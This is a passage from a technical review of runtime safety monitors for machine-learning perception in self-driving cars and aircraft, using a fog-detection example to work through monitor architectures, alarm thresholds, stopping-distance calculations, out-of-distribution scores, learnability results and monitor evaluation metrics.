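3. A safety monitor checks the state of the car, the output of the complex function, or both, against thresholds set during design.
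4. If a threshold is crossed, the monitor directs a switch to stop passing on the complex function's commands.
5. The switch passes on commands from a recovery function instead, which slows the car.

Everything except the complex function must meet the level of assurance the task demands. Nagarajan and colleagues add that every point at which the complex function is to operate must have a monitor that can detect the function's misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the developers must build it or forbid operation at that point. Suppose the car's fog monitor measures contrast in daylight, but there is no evidence that it works on unlit roads at night. Under this rule, the car may not drive itself on those roads at night, even in clear weather, until the developers have a monitor that works in those conditions.

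*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines whether this architecture suits machine learning. In conventional avionics, engineers might build the monitor to level A, the most demanding of five assurance levels, and the complex function only to level C. To justify the lower level, they need to show that the monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the complex function under all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues doubt that anyone can show this for a machine-learning function.

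When the detector of vehicles ahead misses a lorry, it outputs an empty road, which is also the correct output most of the time, so a monitor that checks only the output cannot detect the miss. In the Adelard template, Bloomfield and colleagues point out a similar limit. A model's output can change sharply after a tiny change in the input, and the monitor will not detect this if both outputs lie within the permitted range.

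The fog monitor therefore has to check the conditions. The Adelard template allows for this by dividing the monitor into guards on the environment, the model's internal health and the model's behaviour. In their example, Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards because the safety case needs more confidence in the guards than in the sensor they protect. They also call for an analysis of how separate the guards are from the camera, because a guard that shares the camera's data stream could fail when the camera does.

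One variant that Fenn and colleagues discuss gives the monitor its own sensor, with poor visibility as the example. They report an objection, raised in work on another architecture, that the monitor should use the main system's sensors because those will be better. This objection is strong when the monitor has to understand the whole scene, but weaker for fog, because an instrument can measure how much light the air scatters without detecting any vehicles.

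### Two channels

In a backup design, a second channel takes over when the first reports a failure. Fenn and colleagues note that engineers can detect a loss of function, such as a blank camera, more easily than a wrong output, such as a missed lorry. So for the fog gap, both channels need to run all the time.

The developers can compare the outputs of the two channels or fuse their data. Comparison keeps the channels separate until each has produced its own result. Suppose the stop-sign detector misses 20% of signs in fog, the map lacks 2% of them, and these failures are independent. A car that stops if either channel reports a sign misses 0.4% of signs, while a car that stops only if both report one misses 21.6%. However, the first rule also makes the car stop for false reports from either channel, so the choice between the rules depends on whether a missed sign or a false stop does more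 harm.

When two channels disagree, the system cannot tell from the disagreement which is wrong. With more channels, it can take a vote. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each have a recall of 0.9, meaning that each finds 90% of objects, a majority vote finds 99.1%. This figure holds only if the sensors' failures are independent. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) advises developers not to assume independence and to base estimates of joint failure on experiments where possible.

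Fusion combines the data before reaching a conclusion, so a faint shape in the camera image and a weak radar echo at the same place may together be enough to make the car brake. The Adelard template describes one form of fusion that compares each sensor's output with a prediction from the car's model of its surroundings. If only one sensor's output differs from its prediction, that sensor is probably faulty. If many differ, the surroundings have probably changed, perhaps because a new object has appeared, and the car must update its model. Fusion can use weak evidence that comparing the channels' conclusions would discard, but both channels then depend on the same fusion software.

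### The time budget

Whichever design the developers choose, the car has to stop within the distance at which it can find an obstacle. A car at speed *v* travels *vt* before its brakes act, where *t* is the reaction time, and *v*²/2*a* while braking at a rate *a*. To stop within a sight distance *S*, it needs

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *S*, which gives *v* ≤ −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aS*).

A car might brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road, but developers should assume less on a wet one, say 4 m/s². With 100 metres of visibility, a system that reacts in 0.5 seconds can travel at about 26 m/s and still stop in time, compared with only about 18 m/s for one that relies on a driver who needs 3.5 seconds in all.

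| Sight distance | Highest speed, reaction in 0.5 s | Highest speed, reaction in 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 49 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 50 m | 65 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 100 m | 95 km/h | 63 km/h |
| 150 m | 118 km/h | 84 km/h |

If the car travels at the speed allowed for the quick system but depends on the slow driver, it covers 92 of its 100 metres before the brakes act. It then hits a stationary lorry at about 90 km/h.

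The 3.5-second takeover time is an illustrative assumption, and a safety case needs measured times. An average would mislead, because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. If one driver in twenty needs seven seconds, that driver will travel 123 metres at 18 m/s before braking and hit the lorry at full speed. Protecting that driver would mean slowing to about 12 m/s, or 42 km/h. The developers should therefore test drivers who do not expect an alarm, after a long, uneventful drive, and measure the time until the brakes act rather than until the driver touches the wheel. A driving simulator lets them do this safely in fog. Bloomfield and colleagues call the human side of takeover important but leave it outside their template, so a team that adopts the template must still supply this evidence.

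The sight distance is the range at which the car reliably detects a stationary vehicle. In fog, it is shorter than the meteorological visibility, which is the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains. At half that distance, about 22% remains. If the developers have evidence that the detector works at 22% contrast but not below, the car's sight distance is half the visibility. If they have no evidence that it works in fog at any distance, slowing down alone does not make the car safe, and they need radar or a fallback that ends automatic driving.

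### When the alarm must come

The table gives the speed for steady fog, but the car also has to slow down in time when fog thickens. In the 2017 edition of its standard, ASTM separated hard limits, which the system must never exceed, from trigger thresholds, which start the recovery early enough to allow for every delay. It also distinguished response time from recovery time. Response time runs from sensor input to the start of the recovery. Recovery time is longer, ends when the recovery has worked, and includes the vehicle's movement and any human response.

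At 110 km/h, the hard limit on sight distance is 132 metres, the least the car needs to stop at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay. Suppose the sight distance shrinks by half a metre for every metre the car travels into a fog bank. If the fog monitor and the brakes together take two seconds to respond, the car travels 61 metres and loses about 31 metres of sight distance before it starts to slow. The trigger threshold must therefore be at least 163 metres, which rounds up to 165.

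After that, gentle braking at 2 m/s² is enough. For each metre the car travels while braking, its stopping distance shrinks by a little more than half a metre, which keeps up with the fall in visibility. This design would fail in a fog bank with a sharper edge. If visibility fell from 200 metres to 50 at once, the car would need 152 metres to slow from 110 km/h to 65 km/h at 2 m/s², on top of the 61 metres it covered before braking. Throughout that stretch, it could not stop for a stationary lorry at the limit of visibility. The developers have to state how quickly they expect fog to thicken and collect evidence for it, or use harder braking, a lower speed on roads prone to fog, or warnings from cars ahead.

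The car also needs a rule for speeding up again. If it uses the same 165-metre threshold for slowing down and speeding up, small changes in the fog could make it brake and accelerate repeatedly. A higher threshold for speeding up, such as 200 metres, prevents this.

### The fallback and the hazards it brings

A prompt and correct alarm does not help if the fallback then fails. If the developers assume the worst, that the detector misses every vehicle in dense fog, and their limit is one dangerous error per 1,000 encounters, they need

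P(no timely alarm) + P(timely alarm) × P(fallback fails) ≤ 0.001.

If the fallback hands control to the driver, and one driver in 100 fails to respond in time, the car exceeds the limit tenfold even with a perfect monitor. The limit is easier to meet if the developers can show that the detector misses no more than one vehicle in 20 in fog. The alarm and fallback together can then fail in up to one encounter in 50 without exceeding the limit, provided they don't tend to fail in the same encounters as the detector. The developers must therefore write one requirement for the alarm and the fallback together.

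The 2021 edition of the ASTM standard allows a person to act as the recovery function. It also requires recovery functions to be assured, so the developers need evidence about the driver as well as the software. Handover in fog has a further weakness, because the driver looks through the same fog as the camera. During the handover, the driver may also think the car is still braking when it is not. A safer design starts slowing the car at once, asks the driver to take over, and keeps slowing if the driver does not respond.

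A car that slows down risks being hit from behind. Suppose a car has slowed to 65 km/h in fog with 50 metres of visibility, and a driver approaches from behind at 110 km/h. If that driver reacts in one second and brakes at 4 m/s², the gap closes by 32 metres and the cars do not touch. If the first car has stopped in its lane, the same driver hits it at about 100 km/h. Stopping in lane is more dangerous here than continuing slowly, although many people would regard it as the safest fallback. The requirement should therefore have the car continue slowly or leave the carriageway, and allow it to stop in lane only if it can do neither.

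An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. If a camera system that finds the runway becomes unreliable during the approach, the fallback may be a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. This uses fuel, adds work for the crew and brings the aircraft back into other traffic at low altitude. If the cause was fog over the airport, the aircraft will encounter it again on a second approach, so the requirement must limit the number of attempts and specify a fuel reserve large enough to reach another airport.

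In medicine, a model that reads scans or tissue samples can refer doubtful cases to a clinician. If it refers 10% of 400 samples a day and each takes 15 minutes, the hospital needs ten more hours of specialist time a day. Without that time, patients wait longer or clinicians rush. Keeping a clinician involved also does not remove every hazard. Paterson and colleagues report that using a decision-support system for prostate cancer revealed a hazard its designers had not identified. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue, so a clinician who trusted the marks might underestimate the disease.

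Alarms that come too often can also be dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues list overzealous guards as a reason to doubt a monitor-based safety case, because unnecessary recoveries can lead to unsafe behaviour elsewhere in the system. In the 2017 edition, ASTM warned that false alarms undermine users' confidence, and suggested that repeated recoveries in one mission may mean that the complex function is not performing properly. The requirement for the car therefore needs a limit on false alarms as well as on missed ones. It might read:

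*When its sight distance falls below 165 metres at 110 km/h, the car shall begin to slow within two seconds, and shall keep its speed low enough to stop within its sight distance. The alarm and the slowing together shall fail in no more than one encounter in 1,000. In clear weather, the car shall slow without cause no more than once in 10,000 km.*

The 10,000 km figure is a judgement about how many false alarms drivers and following traffic will tolerate. The developers would repeat the calculation for other speeds and give the thresholds in a table.

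### Deriving monitoring requirements from the safety argument

This requirement rests on assumptions about fog, brakes, drivers and the monitor, and some may turn out to be wrong in service. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, object that developers tend to monitor whatever data happen to be available, or rely only on engineering judgement to decide. They propose deriving the monitoring from the safety argument itself:

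1. Take each element of the argument in turn, including its context and evidence, and ask what foreseeable event in operation could defeat it. Write the answer as a challenge to that element.
2. State what evidence would show that the challenge has become true.
3. For that evidence, define what to monitor, the criterion for judging it and the trigger that counts as a successful challenge.

In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's example, a self-driving vehicle has an object detector that must meet a safety requirement, and the challenge is that its performance in operation falls short. They monitor missed pedestrians across the fleet, use misses per 1,000 miles as the criterion, and set the trigger at 10% above the rate seen in tests. Other triggers are an unapproved software version and a camera not calibrated for more than six months. They count all such checks as runtime monitoring, including office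 procedures, so their term covers much more than a component that can slow a car.

For the fog claim, the method might give these results:

| Claim or assumption | Challenge | What to monitor | Trigger and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests of the detector cover the conditions that the car meets. | The car is in thicker fog than the tests covered. | Sight distance, measured on the car | Below 165 m at 110 km/h: slow down. |
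| Sight falls by no more than half a metre per metre travelled. | Some fog banks have sharper edges. | Sight distance along the road, logged by the fleet | A confirmed steeper fall: lower the speed limit on that stretch. |
| The brakes achieve 4 m/s² on a wet road. | Worn tyres or ice reduce braking. | Deceleration in hard stops | Below 4 m/s²: raise the threshold for that car. |
| Drivers take over within 3.5 seconds. | Drivers in service are slower than those in the trials. | Time from alarm to braking | More late responses than the safety case allows: stop relying on handover. |
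| The fog monitor works. | Dirt covers its sensor. | A self-test every minute | A failed test: treat the condition as fog. |

The car itself must respond to the first and last rows within seconds or minutes. The others provide evidence about the safety case over weeks or months, and each needs someone responsible for it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask for a named organisation to collect the information, and note that for a road vehicle this may involve fleet owners, garages, manufacturers and private owners.

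Triggers based on counts need enough events that chance alone rarely sets them off. If the tests predict 100 misses in a period, chance will push the count more than 10% above that in roughly one period in six. With 400 predicted misses, this happens in about one period in 40. A 10% trigger therefore suits a large fleet that records frequent, minor misses. For rare misses in dense fog, a team would do better to investigate each one.

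When a trigger fires, the team first assesses which parts of the safety case it affects. The team may be able to rebut the challenge, for instance by showing that another sensor compensated for the misses. If not, it must act. The options Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list include avoiding a particular environment, limiting speed and, at the extreme, grounding the fleet. While any such limit applies, the safety case must state it at the top level.

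The method makes developers less likely to overlook an assumption they have written down, but it helps less with assumptions they never noticed. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrate it on a simplified example and leave trials by independent engineers to later work, so it remains open whether the method finds challenges that experienced engineers would have missed.

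## How runtime monitors recognise unreliable model outputs

The car's requirement specifies when the monitor must raise the alarm, but the developers still have to choose what it measures. The car cannot report a lorry that its detector misses, so the monitor has to rely on signs that tend to accompany errors.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors by what they try to detect. Some look for conditions outside the operating domain, some for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training images, and some for inputs that the model gets wrong, even if they resemble the training images. These sets of images differ. For example, a detector may find a lorry in light fog although it never trained on fog, and may miss one on a clear day.

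### Checks on the operating domain

An operating-domain check measures a condition the developers have named and compares it with a limit. To check for fog, the car could carry an instrument that emits light and measures how much the air scatters. This gives β, the rate at which light fades per metre, and the contrast law gives the visibility as 3/β. If the detector's sight distance is half the visibility, as in the earlier example, the alarm threshold of 165 metres corresponds to a visibility of 330 metres, or a β of about 0.009 per metre.

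The camera can supply the same figure if it sees similar road markings at known distances. If the markings' contrast with the road is 0.40 at 20 metres and 0.20 at 60 metres, then e^(−40β) = 0.5, so β is about 0.017 and the visibility is about 173 metres. A car travelling at 110 km/h must slow down in these conditions.

Blur reduces the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, so the monitor can raise an alarm when those differences stay below a limit. It can also detect dirt on the lens by checking for a patch that hardly changes while the car moves.

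Engineers can test each of these rules against a physical reference, but the rules cover only the listed conditions. Dario and colleagues also warn that the limits of the operating domain may not match those of the model. A visibility of 330 metres is a useful threshold only because the developers have linked it to the contrast at which their detector works.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

When developers cannot list the conditions, they can measure how far an input differs from the training images. A classifier turns an image into features, which are internal numbers that summarise it, then turns those features into a score *f*ₖ, called a logit, for each class *k*. Four common measures use different stages of this process.

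| Measure | Formula | Alarm when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | maxₖ exp(*f*ₖ) / Σ_c exp(*f*_c) | low |
| Energy score | *T* log Σ_c exp(*f*_c / *T*) | low |
| Mahalanobis distance, squared | min_c (*z* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_c) | high |
| Reconstruction error | ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² | high |

Here *T* is a constant that the developers choose, *z* is the list of features, *μ*_c is the average of the features for class *c* in training, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. The image is *x*, and *x̂* is a copy of it made by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images.

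Suppose the car's detector outputs "vehicle" and "background" logits of 6 and 1 for a patch of a clear image, and 1 and −4 for a patch of a foggy one. Softmax confidence depends only on the difference between the logits, so it is 0.993 for both. The energy score also depends on how high the logits are. With *T* = 1, it is 6.0 for the clear patch and 1.0 for the foggy one, so an energy threshold of 3 would separate them.

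The Mahalanobis distance scales each feature's departure from its average by how much that feature usually varies. If the features vary independently, a departure of four units adds 1 to the squared distance when the standard deviation is four units, but 16 when it is one unit. A monitor can also use reconstruction error, on the assumption that an autoencoder trained on clear roads will rebuild unfamiliar images badly. This assumption can fail in fog, because a smooth grey image is easy to compress and may produce a smaller error than a detailed clear one.

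Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass. At ten frames a second, this would give the car a false alarm every two seconds in clear weather. The requirement allows one needless slowdown in 10,000 km, or about 3.3 million frames at 110 km/h. The monitor therefore needs a threshold that flags fewer familiar images, and it must combine evidence from several frames. It can use fewer than twenty, because the whole response must take no more than two seconds.

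Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using a classifier's features or confidence in this way. Having unusual features or an uncertain label is not the same as coming from a different distribution. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could flag images of dogs as unfamiliar. Its AUROC was 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Nothing in the training required the network to distinguish cats from dogs. By the same reasoning, if developers train the detector to ignore haze, its features may barely respond to fog, so making the detector more robust could weaken this kind of monitor.

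A poor result can also come from a faulty test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces an AUROC of 0.326 to a benchmark that included a training class among its unfamiliar images. Removing that class raised the AUROC to 0.911.

Object detection adds a further difficulty. Dario and colleagues note that most of these methods were designed for classifying whole images. If the car's detector draws no box around a grey lorry, a monitor that checks only the confidence of the boxes cannot detect the miss.

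### Estimates of uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, perhaps five detectors that started from different random settings. If they estimate the probability that a patch of road contains a vehicle as 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the standard deviation exceeds a limit. Monte Carlo dropout is a similar method that needs only one trained network, which it runs several times with random parts switched off.

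Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) report in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that ensembles did well when compared on safety-related measures. However, five detectors trained on the same clear images may all mistake a grey patch for empty road, in which case the spread of their outputs is close to zero. Li and colleagues also conclude that ensembles do not fix the mismatch they describe.

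Conformal prediction sets the threshold with a statistical guarantee. Suppose the developers have alarm scores for 199 recorded scenes in which the detector failed. They rank the scores and set the threshold at the tenth lowest. A new failure's score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the extended ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

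The guarantee holds no matter how crude the score is, but only if the new failure is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A guarantee based on failures recorded in clear weather therefore does not apply in fog. To guarantee that the monitor misses at most one failure in 1,000, the developers would need at least 999 recorded failures.

Uncertainty wrappers, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, leave the model unchanged and attach an error rate to each output. A decision tree sorts images by factors such as rain, darkness and blur, and each branch has an upper bound on the error rate, calculated from the test images in that branch. With 30 misses in 1,000 images of light fog, the bound at 95% confidence is about 4%. With no misses in 20 images of dense fog, it is about 14%. If the threshold is 5%, the wrapper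 raises an alarm in dense fog because the developers have so few test images of it. A wrapper gives every image in a branch the same bound, so it cannot identify the harder images within that branch. In *A Framework to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets in Assurance Cases*, a set of slides from the same institute, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) propose an argument structure that combines evidence from runtime measures with evidence from design and testing.

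### Internal activations and plausibility checks

Some monitors use the network's internal values as input. Rahman and colleagues describe one method in which developers record the values in a chosen layer during training, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new image produces values outside the recorded region. The simplest region is a range for each unit in the layer. Another method stores patterns of which units are on and off, then counts how many units differ between a new image's pattern and the nearest stored one. If the nearest stored pattern is 10110 and a new image produces 10011, two units differ. The developers choose how many differences to allow.

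A missed lorry may produce the same pattern of internal values as an empty road, and the monitor has stored that pattern as normal. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) adds that these monitors need access to the network's internals and do not account for retraining. When the developers retrain the detector, its internal values change and they must rebuild the monitor.

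Developers can use a probe, a small model that reads the monitored model's internal values, instead of a fixed range. *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applied probes to an open model that turns camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. The probes detected failed tasks at least as well as monitors built on a separate, much larger model.

Plausibility checks compare the detector's output with what objects can physically do. A lorry 80 metres ahead cannot vanish in a tenth of a second, so if the detector has reported one in thirty successive frames and then stops, the monitor can raise an alarm after a set number of frames without it. Dario and colleagues describe a monitor that looks for improbable sizes and positions, changing labels and disappearing objects. Rahman and colleagues describe one that compares the objects found in the left and right images of a stereo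 camera.

These checks work poorly for a lorry that the detector has never reported. In fog, the car may approach a stationary lorry with no earlier detection to contradict the detector's output of an empty road. Both images from a stereo camera may also be equally grey, so comparing them would not reveal the lorry.

### Training a monitor on degraded images

A learned predictor of failure is a second model trained on the successes and mistakes of the first. The developers need many mistakes to train it. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, produced them by deliberately degrading good images. Their example was a classifier for seven German speed-limit signs that got 98% of 4,110 small test images right. They built its monitor in seven steps:

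1. They identified what could degrade the images. They chose fog and heavy rain and simulated the effects as haze and blur. Haze changes each pixel *x* to (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*, where *C* is the colour of the fog and ε is its strength. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.
2. They applied every combination of five levels of haze and five of blur to all 4,110 images, which gave 25 sets and 102,750 images. After inspecting the first results for realism, they lowered the maximum strengths to 0.8 for haze and 0.6 for blur.
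3. They ran the classifier on each set and recorded its accuracy.
4. They labelled each set by that accuracy. At 70% or more, the car may drive normally. Between 40% and 70%, it must limit its speed, and below 40%, it must end automatic driving. Fifteen sets fell into the top group, seven into the middle and three into the bottom.
5. They shuffled the images within each group and kept 82,200 for training and 20,550 for testing.
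6. They trained a second neural network to assign a single image to one of the three groups.
7. They tested this monitor, which assigned 92% of the images correctly.

A monitor that always chose the top group would have scored about 60%, since 15 of the 25 sets belong there. So the monitor learned something useful, but its 92% score is not the share of classifier errors it catches, because each image carries the label of its whole set. If the classifier is 72% accurate on a set, every image in that set counts as safe, including the 28% that the classifier gets wrong. The monitor thus learned to judge how degraded an image is, which only indirectly indicates an error. Vardal and colleagues also shuffled the degraded images before dividing them, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both training and testing.

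At a visibility of *V*, a sign at distance *d* keeps a share e^(−3*d*/*V*) of its contrast, which equals 1 − ε in the haze formula. The strongest haze in the experiment leaves 20% of the contrast, as for a sign at about half the visibility. The experiment therefore did not cover more distant signs, and it included no real fog.

The car's developers could adapt the method by reusing their synthetic fog images, since uniform haze would hide near and far lorries equally. They would record the detector's miss rate at each visibility and use it to label the images. Vardal and colleagues point out that the choice of labels affects how many risky outputs the monitor misses and how many false warnings it gives.

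### Monitors built on vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can recognise many conditions without special training. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four of them on 2,320 images of 232 concepts, including twelve kinds of weather. The best instructions gave definitions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and used separate prompts for weather, signs and other categories. With this approach, engineers can add a condition to the operating domain by changing the text instead of training another model.

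Each image had only one label, so Ünal and colleagues measured how often a model found the labelled concept but not how often it reported concepts that were absent. A model that reported fog in every image would get a perfect score on the foggy ones. Most of the images also show daytime scenes. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

These models may be most useful for unusual combinations of ordinary objects, such as Koopman's road worker holding a stop sign, which no visibility meter can detect. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) applies a layered monitor of this kind to real driving data.

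A model asked directly whether a situation is unsafe may miss most unsafe cases. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of two models in simulated driving scenarios that were new to the monitor. On their own, the models identified only about 5% and 39% of the unsafe cases. Adding a small scorer trained on each model's internal values, with a threshold set by conformal prediction, raised these figures to 89.6% and 88.4%. The original frames came from continuous drives, so neighbouring frames were nearly alike, which breaks the assumption behind the conformal guarantee.

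Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they choose a path, which gives a monitor another output to check. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests language models as judges of whether the reasoning matches the path. It scores them by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect judge. Four judges scored between 0.56 and 0.62 when given only the coordinates of the path, and between 0.65 and 0.82 when also given its position relative to the lanes. A judge that checks only consistency would still accept a path based on false reasoning, such as driving straight on when the model has wrongly concluded that the road is empty and there is a lorry ahead.

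Vision-language models can also hallucinate, for instance by reporting objects that are not there. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) concludes that neither runtime nor design-time measures against hallucination are sufficient alone. For the fog alarm, a visibility meter is faster and easier to assure than a vision-language model, so the model makes more sense as an addition for conditions that no simple instrument measures.

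### Where the monitors disagree

Suppose the car is travelling at 110 km/h in fog with 120 metres of visibility, and a lorry is 40 metres ahead. The lorry keeps 37% of its contrast, and the detector finds it. Later, on a clear day, an overturned lorry lies across the road and the detector misses it. Three monitors might respond as follows:

| Monitor | Lorry in fog, found | Overturned lorry in clear air, missed |
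|---|---|---|
| Visibility check | Alarm: the sight distance is only 60 metres. | No alarm: the air is clear. |
| Mahalanobis distance from clear training images | Alarm, if fog changes the features enough. | Alarm only if the lorry produces unusual features. |
| Failure predictor trained on added haze and blur | No alarm: the detector handled similar images. | No alarm: the image has neither haze nor blur. |

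The predictor's output for this lorry is correct, but the visibility check shows that the car is driving too fast for the fog. The car needs 132 metres to stop and could not detect another stationary lorry until it was 60 metres away. A monitor that predicts errors in the current image therefore cannot replace a check on the stopping distance.

On the clear day, only the Mahalanobis distance might raise an alarm, and it will not if the missed vehicle is a pale trailer that blends into a bright sky. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that developers should judge monitors by the wrong outputs they catch, because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are unsafe.

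Salvi and colleagues found similar disagreements in real driving images. Their monitor sorts scenes into overlapping groups by weather, place, time of day and image quality, and learns which groups are unreliable for a publicly available detector. From about 6,000 images, it formed ten groups. It rated a group of snowy city streets in daytime as reliable, but rated two others as unreliable, one of clear city streets at night and one of overcast streets in daytime. A monitor that banned snow and allowed clear weather would have rejected the reliable snowy scenes and accepted the unreliable clear ones. "Reliable" is relative here, since their safety case puts the misperception rate across the eight groups they kept at about 23%.

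They also give an example of an error on a frame labelled as a clear highway in daytime. The frame's brightness, contrast and clearness almost exactly match those of their typical unreliable night scene, so the label may well be wrong. A monitor that measured brightness would treat the frame as dark, while one that relied on the label would not.

### When unfamiliar inputs are detectable in principle

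A better score might seem able to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs altogether. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no method can do so in every case. Their theory assumes that a method trains only on examples from a familiar distribution. In use, it receives a mixture in which an unknown share α comes from an unfamiliar distribution. Its risk is

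*R* = (1 − α)*R*_in + α*R*_out,

where *R*_in is the average loss on familiar inputs and *R*_out the average loss on unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable for a collection of such pairs of distributions if one method works for all of them. For every pair, its expected risk must approach the lowest that its class of models allows as the training set grows.

If the collection contains every possible pair, detection is learnable only with a trivial class of models. The difficulty arises when the two distributions overlap, because the best decision about an input that could come from either one depends on α and on the unfamiliar distribution, neither of which can be inferred from the training examples.

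Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. This happens if the class of models has limited capacity (a finite VC dimension), can reject any given input and can accept infinitely many. The familiar examples always leave gaps between them, and unfamiliar inputs might lie in any gap. For standard neural networks without overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so meeting it gives little practical assurance.

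These results rule out a universal detector, but not good detectors for particular kinds of input. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable under suitable conditions when a minimum distance separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A method can then accept inputs close to a training example and reject the rest. They warn that detection may be unlearnable when unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) reach similar conclusions when they measure success by how well a score ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

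Both papers define an unfamiliar input as one whose correct label is not among the model's classes. Their theorems do not strictly apply to a lorry in fog, because it is still a vehicle. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, do not use labels in their definition, so it covers fog. They also relax the definition of learnability by letting the amount of training data depend on the distribution. Detection can still be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, but a minimum distance between them makes it learnable in this weaker sense. To state in advance how many examples are enough, they need a further assumption, such as a limit on how widely the familiar inputs spread. A safety case needs this number because the developers have to justify when they stopped collecting data.

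Fog thickens gradually, so no minimum distance separates clear images from slightly foggy ones. Images of dense fog are much further from clear ones and easier to separate. Developers can also avoid the central assumption of these theorems by training the monitor on examples of fog or measuring visibility directly.

### Whether a learned monitor inherits the data gap

If the developers have only twenty images of dense fog for the detector, they have only those twenty for a monitor that learns from images. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor's accuracy depends heavily on the quality and amount of its training data. Vardal and colleagues create artificial haze, but a monitor trained on it may fail in real fog, just as a detector might. A score based only on clear images can be trained without images of fog, but the developers still need some to show that it works.

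The usual reply is that recognising fog can be easier than detecting objects through it. Fog changes most of the image, so a monitor can average over hundreds of thousands of pixels, whereas the distant lorry covers perhaps 1,600. Images of empty foggy roads are useful for training the monitor, and a visibility meter can label them automatically. In Vardal and colleagues' experiment, the monitor learned to recognise severely degraded images, fewer than 40% of which the classifier got right. This supports the reply, though only for haze produced by the same formula in training and testing.

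The reply is strongest when the sensor does not capture the needed information. When visibility is 30 metres, no software can use the image to detect a lorry 93 metres away, but the fog itself is obvious. The reply is weaker when only a small part of the image lacks the information, as with the pale trailer against the sky.

A runtime monitor can recognise a rare condition if the condition has a simple sign, as fog, heavy rain and darkness do. This does not work for a rare type of lorry, because the monitor would have to find the lorry to recognise that it is rare, and the detector already fails to find it.

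Runtime monitors can detect some changes in the world but may miss others. A new camera alters every image, so a monitor can detect the change from overall brightness or colour. A new design of rear light alters only a few pixels, and a learned monitor may miss it if, like the detector, it was trained before the design appeared.

A runtime monitor cannot be relied on to recognise most situations of an unknown kind, because nobody can specify what it should look for, and the learnability results rule out a general guarantee. An out-of-distribution score may still catch inputs that are very different from the training images. This is useful, but it is not enough to support a claim that the monitor covers unknown situations.

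When the problem is proving the detector's reliability, a monitor helps only if the monitor's reliability is easier to prove. Showing that it misses no more than one fog bank in 1,000 still takes about 3,000 independent fog banks without a miss, but those fog banks need not contain a vehicle. If test cars enter dense fog ten times for every vehicle they meet in it, the driving required falls from 150 million km to 15 million km.

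## Testing a runtime monitor

The car's developers can test a fog monitor on its own by driving the car into fog and checking that the monitor raises the alarm. To measure how many collisions it would prevent and how often it would slow the car unnecessarily, they have to test it together with the detector and, if they can, with the brakes and the traffic as well.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

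Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that cover both questions. The tester gives each output of the model two scores. The safety return, *R*_S, adds up how safe the situations that follow are, and the mission return, *R*_M, adds up how much useful work the system does in them. Let *f* be the model, *m* the monitor and *g* an imaginary model that is always right. The measures are then averages over all the inputs in the test:

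- Safety gain is the average of *R*_S(*f*, *m*) − *R*_S(*f*), the hazard that the monitor removes.
- Residual hazard is the average of *R*_S(*g*) − *R*_S(*f*, *m*), the hazard that remains with the monitor in place.
- Availability cost is the average of *R*_M(*f*) − *R*_M(*f*, *m*), the useful operation that the monitor takes away.

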